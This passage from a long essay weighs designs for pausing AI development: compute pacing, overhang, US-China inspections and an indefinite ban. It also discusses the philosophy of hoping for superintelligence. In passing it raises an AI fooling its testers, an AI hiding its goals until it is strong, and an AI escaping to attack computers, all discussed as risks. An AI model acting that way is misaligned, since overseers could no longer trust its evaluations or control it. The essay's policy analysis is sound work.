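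People who propose pacing often want to promise both that the danger will stay below some limit, such as 1% a month, and that the delay won't be long enough for a rival to take the lead. Gan asks whether a company could keep both promises. Without safety research, the last system in the scenario would be about 57 times too dangerous. Researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times, which would take about 17 months even with all the company's computers. The company has 30 months, the usual 18 plus a year of delay, but it also needs some computers to make progress. It therefore can't keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

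One plan needs only slightly more than that. The company spends the first year entirely on safety, then makes the progress it would have made at full speed. By then it has four times as much computing power, so an eighth of it can do what half would have done before, and the company puts the rest into safety. If safety research is about 70% as productive as Gan assumes, this plan reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%.

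Under this plan, customers would get nothing for the first two years. Gan calculates that they would lose only 13% of the value of five years of service, because far more computing power is available later. But an AI company could hardly survive two years without customers unless a government paid for it. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the company can keep both promises with a safety period of only seven and a half months, and customers lose about 4%.

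These numbers are based on guesses by the AI Futures Project, so they don't show that a year's pause would cut the risk to 8%. The plan also depends on lessons from weaker systems still applying to stronger ones. If a clever system can fool its testers, they may think they have halved the danger when they haven't. That is a reason to pause later, when researchers can study a stronger system, as Bostrom recommends. However, a later pause wouldn't reduce the risk people took before it began.

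### Computing power that piles up

Companies can keep buying chips during a pause in AI training. A compute overhang is the computing power that builds up while training is held back and allows a sudden jump afterwards.

In Gan's scenario, a company that paused for a year at the start would have four times as much computing power when it resumed. If it again put half of that into making AI more capable, research would go twice as fast as it would have a year earlier. The company would then reach the scenario's endpoint in about 11 months instead of 18, so the pause would delay it by only about five months. People would also have less time to react to each new system.

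To avoid this, the company has to limit its research after the pause as well. Gan's plan cuts the share of computing power for capability research from a half to an eighth. Governments could also restrict chips. The overhang might also be smaller than in the model, because investors may buy fewer chips if nobody can use them for training.

During a pause, researchers could also keep finding ways to train the same AI with less computing power, even if nobody was allowed to try them on a large scale. In the extreme case Bostrom describes, the pause lasts until people can run superintelligence on consumer hardware, and by then no government can control it.

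### How long a mutual pause could last

A country that pauses alone may stay ahead for longer than its original lead. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates that a rival six months behind would need twelve months to catch up. The rival would slow down as the gap closes because it gets 81% of its progress at the start by copying the leader, and it would have less left to copy.

But restraint by one country can also increase the danger for the world. Gan finds this for a cap on the leader's monthly risk and for a lag before it can use new models in research, a measure much like Amodei's waiting period. Both make the leader safer. They also slow it down mostly near the end, so a rival that keeps racing can draw level when AI is already very powerful. Setting aside fixed shares of computing power for customers and safety spreads the delay more evenly. (The AI Futures Project's example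 of a lag is nine months, so a wait of 60 days should matter less.)

A pause by both the United States and China avoids this problem as long as neither could secretly resume and get ahead before the other noticed and restarted its own programme. Inspections provide the warning each country needs, but they cost money. Gan concludes that the agreement can hold as long as the inspections needed to deter cheating cost no more than either country gains from the pause.

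A pause gets harder to maintain every month because computing power keeps growing even while both countries comply, so a cheater could catch up with the frozen frontier in less time. The country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up in secret at the start of the pause, but less than six after two years. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worthwhile when this time falls below about seven months.

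| Terms of the agreement | How long cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| Basic inspections | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 months |
| Inspections cost twice as much | It never begins |

None of these comes close to the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's own plan. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. The United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and start again in 2040. Each would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and companies could train AI only in audited centres.

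Gan's dates depend on invented values for what each country stands to gain, so there is no particular reason to expect a real agreement to collapse in its nineteenth month. The mechanism is more convincing, because an agreement that limits training but not chips becomes harder to police over time. Limiting chips as well, or making inspections cheaper, would delay the collapse. Even a good agreement might never begin, since it can still make sense for each country to race if it expects the other to.

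If China had as much computing power as the United States but was still six months behind, it could catch up 4.4 months after a US halt instead of 12. Deterring it would then take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. This supports the limits on chip exports that Amodei favors. But it is awkward to ask China to admit inspectors while denying it chips, and Beijing could reasonably demand that the limits end as part of any deal.

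### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

So far the US and Chinese governments have agreed to talk. After a summit in September, they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). They discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said he and Xi Jinping had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks includes that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026).

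A hotline would help if an AI system escaped and attacked computers in both countries, because each government could quickly tell the other that it had not ordered the attack. It would do little to expose a secret training run. That would require something like the inspections in Gan's model, and "joint guardrails" fall far short of letting foreigners count chips. Still, a modest start does not rule out more. American and Soviet leaders set up a hotline in 1963 and signed their first treaty limiting nuclear arsenals in 1972, though a nine-year wait would be far too long if AI keeps improving at its present speed.

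The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on September 29, tests whether companies can cooperate within one country. Amodei writes in his second essay that the accord recommends steps similar to his evaluators for the whole industry. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

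These commitments concern oversight and don't slow anyone down, but a later slowdown would be easier to enforce if auditors already knew how each company used its models and computers. Inspectors from another country could also build on the auditors' methods. The commitments are voluntary, though, and a company can abandon one when it becomes expensive, which is also when it matters most.

### The case for a full ban

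Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, propose stopping altogether. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of AI training runs and forbid dangerous research until people can develop AI without risking disaster. Everyone could keep using today's safe applications. Yudkowsky and Soares, also at the institute, want a global ban that also covers the computing infrastructure for advanced AI and research into better algorithms. Bostrom notes that the treaty they propose would have no end date, although they hope that a team of genetically engineered geniuses will help humanity build superintelligence safely.

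A ban makes most sense if nobody knows what speed is safe. Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog at 90 kilometres an hour near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He first read Amodei as proposing to slow down to about 50, but after the second essay he thought 85 was closer. He wants to stop the car because it may go over the edge at either speed. Amodei would answer that pausing is neither feasible nor desirable, and that people can foresee more of the danger than the analogy implies as they study each model. They disagree mostly about how much of the danger people can foresee.

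A ban also has practical advantages over a speed limit. Inspectors can check whether a data centre is doing a giant training run much more easily than they can judge whether the run carries a 1% risk. If the ban covers chips and research too, much less unused computing power and knowledge would build up that could allow a sudden jump in capabilities when it ends. Companies could not argue that their own system was the safe exception, and nobody would have to guess how productive safety research will be before agreeing to the ban.

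A ban would be hard to sustain. Better algorithms, which researchers might still discover in secret, would let people train dangerous AI on fewer chips, so the legal limit on chips would have to keep falling and inspectors would have to search ever smaller sites. A ban of many decades would also outlast most people alive today. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that, but someone who puts the risk at 10% could reasonably support a pause of several years and reject an indefinite ban.

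### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Some come from bad timing. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. If activists call for a pause and are ignored, and no disaster follows, people may ignore the next warning. A waiting period that starts when a company builds a much stronger model largely avoids these problems, because it takes effect only when there is something new to examine.

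Regulators could also produce what Bostrom calls safety theatre, in which companies fill in forms that do nothing to reduce the real danger. Rules based on estimates of risk are especially vulnerable to this, because experts disagree so much about those estimates. Lifland therefore prefers to cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research, because inspectors can measure it. A company could still do dangerous research below the cap, but it couldn't get around the rule just by hiring more optimistic assessors.

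Dangerous work may also move to secret programmes or less scrupulous countries. Bostrom is particularly worried about an exemption for national security, which would shift AI development towards the military, with less openness and more attention to destructive uses. An agreement that covers military data centres would avoid that shift, though generals will resist letting foreign inspectors into them. Even a false accusation of cheating could cause a conflict.

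Other problems depend on how much AI activity stops. A complete halt could cause a recession and make people fight over limited resources. It would also leave the world living longer with today's dangerous AI systems, without better ones that might defend against them. Limiting only the most powerful training runs would do less economic damage. Bostrom also thinks some campaigners could turn to violence and AI companies could unite against safety researchers, which no inspection scheme can prevent. But he thinks even a failed campaign might bring more money for safety work.

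| Design | Failures it mostly avoids | Failures it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One company delays a model | Tyranny, permanent ban | Rivals carry on, little time gained |
| National waiting period for each new model | Pausing too early, large overhang | Foreign rivals catch up |
| Cap on estimated risk | Stopping harmless work | Disputed estimates, safety theatre |
| US-China pause with inspections | One side overtaking the other | Secret programmes, overhang unless it limits chips |
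| Open-ended global ban | Resuming before AI is safe, overhang if it covers chips and research | Permanent ban, tyrannical enforcer |

The failures in the last row are the hardest to repair. A government that can find every forbidden computer can probably also find its critics. To reduce this danger, inspectors could monitor a few hundred large data centres rather than everyone's laptops, and several countries could share control of the inspections. But monitoring only large data centres works only as long as dangerous AI needs them. A ban that continues after that will need much more intrusive enforcement.

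It is also hard to design a pause that neither becomes permanent nor ends too soon. If it expires on a fixed date unless governments renew it, they can't make it permanent by doing nothing, but they may let it expire before anyone knows how to align superintelligence. If it lasts until developers prove that their systems are safe, officials could keep asking for more proof. A treaty could set an expiry date and include public safety tests for governments to consult when they vote on renewal. They would have to write the tests before the pause began, because afterwards every company and country would know which result it wanted.

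## What it is reasonable to hope for

Even people who want AI to slow down often hope for what superintelligence might bring, such as a much longer life. *Hope and Its Place in Mind* (Pettit, 2004) considers people who badly want a life-extending drug to appear before they reach their sixties but don't know whether it will. Pettit denies that this desire and uncertainty are enough for hope in the full sense. Whether Pettit is right matters here because a hope that leads people to act is much more dangerous than one that only makes them daydream.

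### What hope is

Philosophers usually begin with the standard account, on which hoping for something means wanting it and believing that it is possible but not certain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nearly everyone in the debate agrees that people can hope for something extremely unlikely. Axios quotes Amodei calling the transition "both turbulent and inevitable". If he is sure that it is coming, then on the standard account he can't hope that it comes, but he can hope that it goes well.

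*Philosophy of Hope* (Milona 2020) discusses two cases that suggest the standard account is too weak. In the film *The Shawshank Redemption*, the prisoners Andy and Red both want to be free and, on one reading, agree about their chances of escaping. Andy's hope of getting out sustains him, while Red despairs. The philosopher Adrienne Martin imagines two cancer patients, Alan and Bess, who join a trial of a drug that has less than a 1% chance of curing them. Both know the odds and want a cure equally. Alan joins mainly to help future patients, but Bess says the tiny chance of a cure keeps her going. The standard account can't explain these differences, because the people in each pair have the same desire and the same belief.

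Bovens (2021), in *Hope*, adds that hoping for something requires spending some time imagining it. A fan of the singer Lana Del Rey may want her to perform nearby, and know that she might, but Bovens doesn't count this as hoping if the fan never gives it much thought. His condition rules out hopes that never cross a person's mind, but it doesn't distinguish Andy from Red, because a prisoner can picture freedom in detail and still despair of it.

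Pettit thinks hope also involves resolve, which he explains by comparing hope with precaution. Homeowners who accept a builder's quote of $100,000 would be wise to budget as if the work will cost $110,000, even if they trust the builder. Similarly, people who hope act as if what they want will happen, or has a good chance of happening, so that they don't lose heart. Someone who gives up because they have only a 10% chance probably ends up with less than that, and hope brings the chance back up to 10%. Martin objects that Bess could hope intensely for a cure and still prepare her family for her death.

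Martin proposes that hope includes a licence to plan. Bess thinks her odds of a cure are good enough to permit planning for it and daydreaming about it, and she treats her wish to live as a reason to do so. She doesn't have to pretend the odds are better than they are. Milona finds this too intellectual, since people also have hopes they reject. For example, someone may hope to repair a relationship with an abusive partner while refusing to plan for it.

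Martin's account probably fits hopes about AI best, because it lets people hope for a good outcome while preparing for a bad one. Pettit's comparison is also useful, since people can choose hope for one decision and precaution for another. For example, an alignment researcher can reasonably work as if the problem has a solution, because otherwise she may stop looking for one, but her employer should allow for the possibility that she has failed when deciding whether to launch.

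### Soon, at all, or well

Someone who hopes for superintelligence may hope that it comes soon, that it comes at all, or that it goes well if it comes. People easily confuse these hopes, but someone can hope that it goes well without wanting it to come soon, or at all.

In his case for haste, Bostrom uses the comparison of a patient with a bad heart who is considering an operation. She hopes the operation will go well if she has it, and that hope is equally strong whether or not she wants the operation and however soon she wants it. She may hope never to need it, because a new drug might work instead. She may want it but hope for a delay, because a better surgeon arrives in the spring. If she is getting worse quickly, she will probably hope to have it this week.

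People can also want an early date for reasons that have little to do with the result. A surgeon who is paid for each operation has such a reason, and so does an AI company with large debts.

Yudkowsky and Soares hope that superintelligence goes well and comes eventually, but not soon. Someone who never wants it built can still hope that it goes well if others build it anyway. People on every side hope for a good outcome, so that hope can't explain why some of them want to hurry.

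### When to want the transition at all

A simple test shows when a person should prefer that the transition happens. Let U0 be the value to that person of a future without it, U1 the value of a good transition and U2 the value of a bad one. If the chance of a good transition is p, its average value is p × U1 + (1 − p) × U2. That is better than U0 if

p > (U0 − U2) / (U1 − U2)

Suppose a good transition is worth 100 and a bad one means immediate death, which counts as 0. A man with a few months to live might value his future without the transition at 5. He should want the transition if its chance of going well is above 5%. A healthy, content young woman might value hers at 80, so she needs a chance above 80%. If the chance is 50%, he should hope for the transition and she should hope against it, even if they agree about everything AI will do.

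A bad transition might also be worse than death, for example if the survivors lived in permanent servitude. The table shows the chance of success each of them needs.

| Person | Value without a transition | If a bad one means death (0) | If a bad one is worse than death (−100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravely ill man | 5 | 5% | 52.5% |
| Young, content woman | 80 | 80% | 90% |

The man has little to lose only if death is the worst that can happen to him. The result depends just as much on how good a good transition would be. If a good transition were worth 1,000 instead of 100, and a bad one still meant death, the young woman would need only an 8% chance of a good one. Nobody has lived through either outcome, so people have to guess these values.

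Like Bostrom's simple test, this one leaves out later launches, so it can't show whether to hope for a transition *soon*. Suppose a launch today has an 85% chance of going well, a launch in ten years has a 95% chance, and the young woman has a 99% chance of living that long. A launch today is then worth 85 to her and the later one about 94, even without counting the ten years in between, so she should hope for superintelligence later rather than now. The ill man will die before the later launch, so waiting is worth only 5 to him.

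The calculation also leaves out other people. Suppose the young woman is the ill man's daughter, and he cares about her as much as about himself. Their futures without the transition are together worth 85, and a good transition would be worth 200. He should then hope for the transition only if the chance of a good one is at least 42.5%, rather than 5%.

The test leaves out disappointing outcomes between good and bad, though people could add them by giving each one a value and a probability. It also ignores risk aversion. Passing the test gives a person a reason to want the transition, but it doesn't mean that other people have consented to it.

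### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

As a teenager, Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), he recalled reading a passage by Vinge about the singularity and knowing at once how he would spend the rest of his life. In *Sites* (1996), a message to a mailing list, he announced an essay that he thought would interest "all humans on the planet Earth". It offered an interim meaning of life, which was to reach the singularity "as fast as possible".

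Eliezer Yudkowsky once thought it was safe to build superhuman AI quickly because he believed that greater intelligence brings better morals. He had worked out his own ethics by thinking hard, and nobody can explain a moral dilemma to a chimpanzee, so he concluded that a mind far above the human level would be far more moral than any human. *My Childhood Death Spiral* (Read the Sequences), a later essay criticising his younger self, calls this the belief that superintelligence implies "supermorality".

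By 1997 he thought he could prove that building superintelligence was right. If life has no meaning, he reasoned, it doesn't matter what anyone does, so people can ignore that possibility. If life does have a meaning, humans have failed to find it in 2,500 years of philosophy, so they need a superintelligence to find it for them. By this reasoning, if the superintelligence then killed everyone, either that would be the right thing to do or nothing would be right or wrong.

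He explains the flaw in Read the Sequences' *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. He had assumed, without noticing, that any mind that worked out what it should do would inevitably do it, and that what it worked out would be what humans mean by "right". Without that assumption, a superintelligence could understand human morality perfectly and not care about it.

Yudkowsky gave up the assumption gradually. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he treated benevolence as something an AI's designers have to produce. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) describes how, in late 2002, he looked back at his 1997 proposals and finally understood what they would have led to. In an answer for Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he imagined developers who teach an AI that happy, smiling people are valuable. At first the AI makes people smile and seems to work, but once it is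 clever enough, it fills the universe with microscopic smiley faces. More intelligence would not correct this mistake, because the AI would only get better at making the faces.

His estimate of how much superintelligence could do changed much less. The power of intelligence to transform the world had drawn him to superintelligence, and that power now frightens him because he no longer expects good morals to come with it.

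In 1997 he also had reasons for speed that resemble today's. People were dying every day, and he feared that tiny self-replicating weapons might arrive before superintelligence. He later concluded that good reasons for hurrying don't make the task any easier. He is right, but the reasons still affect how much risk is worth taking, just as a patient's failing heart doesn't make surgery easier but may be a good reason to operate.

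It is hard to say what Yudkowsky's reversal proves. He found a real gap in his old argument, which anyone who still relies on superintelligence being moral has to fill. But the gap shows only that a good outcome isn't guaranteed. His present view, that a bad outcome is almost certain, needs the further premises about how training produces goals and why people would lose. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, a critical look at his record, began from the impression that a dramatic and seemingly overconfident belief had guided his work at each stage, though its writer wasn't sure they could defend such a general claim. Still, having once been too confident that superintelligence would be good, Yudkowsky could now be too confident that it would be deadly.

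### Hoping without a guarantee

The futurist David Wood calls himself a "singularitarian", but he doesn't share the young Yudkowsky's confidence. Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance* sets out his view that AI with general intelligence is possible and could arrive within a few decades. He thinks it would change human life fundamentally and be very hard to control once it began to emerge, and that the result could be dreadful or wonderful.

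Wood rejects the idea that superintelligence would bring "superethics". Clever people are often not good, and an AI's idea of perfect ethics might not match ours. Even if an ideal AI would protect humanity, the one people build could have defects, or its makers could stop it from refusing a harmful task. His position is compatible with hoping that superintelligence goes well, but he gives no odds, so it can't settle whether to want it soon. He insists that people must prevent the harm before such an AI exists, because they won't be able to fight it afterwards.

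In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) writes that he had worked on AI for several years when he began to doubt whether he should work on science or technology at all. He considered becoming an anti-AI activist and taking his book on neural networks offline, but decided that such gestures were short-sighted. He is looking for a wise optimism that takes the danger into account, one that would let civilisation benefit from science and technology while providing enough safety to survive them. He asks whether people have the ideas and institutions to do that.

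Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who asked in 1955 whether humanity could survive technology. Von Neumann thought it unreasonable to demand a complete recipe in advance. People could name only the qualities they would need: "patience, flexibility, intelligence". His most hopeful answer was that humanity had faced similar tests before and seemed to have an inborn ability to come through them, "after varying amounts of trouble". Nielsen finds this record good enough that he would probably leave the problem to future generations if superintelligence were not on the horizon. As with misuse, he worries about how fast AI could produce new dangers.

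Amodei shows more trust at the end of *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he writes that in the darkest circumstances, humanity tends to find the strength and wisdom it needs, seemingly at the last minute. This is weak as a forecast. Humanity's record of survival is less reassuring than it looks, because nobody would be here to remember a complete failure. A last-minute rescue also requires people to recognize that time is running out, and they might not if an AI system hid its goals until it was strong enough to act on them.

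Amodei's trust is easier to defend as encouragement. Pettit points out that people in a group will do their share only if they expect others to do theirs, and that they seldom have good enough evidence to expect this. Groups get around the problem by openly agreeing to act as if everyone will contribute. Companies and governments that want to slow down together face the same problem, and they may need some shared hope to begin, though it can't replace inspections.

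Nielsen's position is the most reasonable of the three because he treats past successes as evidence but also asks whether the conditions behind them still hold. The philosopher William James called a similar attitude *meliorism*. The meliorist thinks the world's salvation is possible, while the optimist thinks it is certain and the pessimist thinks it is impossible.

### Does hope make people misjudge the odds?

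Hope can make a risky transition look safer than it is. The philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer complained that hope makes what people wish for seem probable, and called it a "folly of the heart". Bovens suggests two ways this could happen. People who imagine something often and vividly may begin to confuse the picture with evidence. They may also generalise from cases where hope can improve the outcome, such as jumping across a creek, to cases where it has no effect, such as whether Sunday will be sunny.

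Both of these could distort judgements about AI. A researcher's hope may help her solve alignment, but it doesn't affect whether a finished system is safe. Enthusiasm about intelligence distorted the young Yudkowsky's judgement so much that he expected superintelligence to travel faster than light.

Hope can also make people passive. In the 1990s Anders Sandberg warned that the idea of the singularity could lead to cultishness and passivity. Yudkowsky dismissed this at first because he couldn't imagine reading about the singularity and then sitting back to wait for it. He conceded the point in *Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0* (1997), after a professor who had read his essay talked of retiring. *Wanting to pull clouds*, an outline for a book on the psychology of hope, links even hope based on true beliefs to inattention and making excuses.

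Passivity is not always a fault. Milona discusses Katie Stockdale's example of a poor single mother with several jobs, who hopes for racial and gender equality but has no time or money to fight for it. It would be harsh to tell her to stop hoping. Most people have about as little influence over superintelligence as she has over equality. Those who run AI companies have a great deal of influence, so they have less excuse for waiting for someone else to make it safe.

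Despair distorts judgement too. In April 1902 a reporter asked the physicist Lord Kelvin whether there was any hope of solving the problem of flight. Kelvin said he saw none, and that no aeroplane would ever be a practical success. The Wright brothers flew the following year. James asked why being fooled by hope should be "so much worse than dupery through fear". People who are sure that alignment is impossible may overlook a method that works, and if they believe everyone is doomed whatever they do, they may decide they might as well race.

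But the two mistakes aren't always equally bad, because those who survive a needless delay can still launch, whereas a fatal launch can't be undone. James's question is a good argument against giving up on safety research but a much weaker one for launching.

Pettit denies that hope requires self-deception, since people who hope can know the odds and openly decide not to dwell on them. He allows that they may ask others to spare them discouraging evidence. That is reasonable for a cancer patient who has already chosen her treatment, but it would be reckless for the head of an AI company, who has to hear such evidence before deciding whether to launch.

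### Hoping for a gamble with other people's lives

The gravely ill man who hopes for a launch tomorrow is hoping that somebody will risk the lives of eight billion people, most of whom have not agreed to the risk. It may seem wrong of him even to hope for this.

Bovens discusses a similar case from the novelist Minae Mizumura, who wrote about a daughter worn out by caring for her ailing mother. Part of her hopes that her mother will die soon. Bovens thinks it would be disingenuous to say that she hopes only for a life without caregiving, since she can have that life only if her mother dies. But people have little control over their hopes, which may follow a desire they reject on reflection. The daughter can have this hope and still look after her mother well.

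The ill man can likewise hope for an early launch while still voting to wait. This defence works best if his hope is only a wish that he thinks about. If Pettit and Martin are right, a stronger hope also shapes what people do. It might lead him to campaign against safety tests, which would help impose the risk on others. His actions are therefore easier to criticise than his hope.

Bovens also thinks that hope helps people take good gambles by drawing their attention to what they might win. The economist Paul Samuelson once offered a colleague a coin toss that would win him $200 or lose him $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such tosses. A single toss is a good bet, with an average gain of $50, and over a hundred tosses the chance of losing any money is below one in 2,000. Bovens argues that people who accept good gambles one after another do well in the long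 run.

That advice fits careers and investments much better than superintelligence. Samuelson's colleague could lose the first toss and still make up the loss over the next 99, but humanity could not recover from a launch that killed everyone. Someone can avoid wishing that bet on others by hoping for a launch under stricter conditions, for example only after the risk has become small and the people exposed to it have had a say. The ill man may not live to see such a launch, but he could hope for it on his daughter's behalf.
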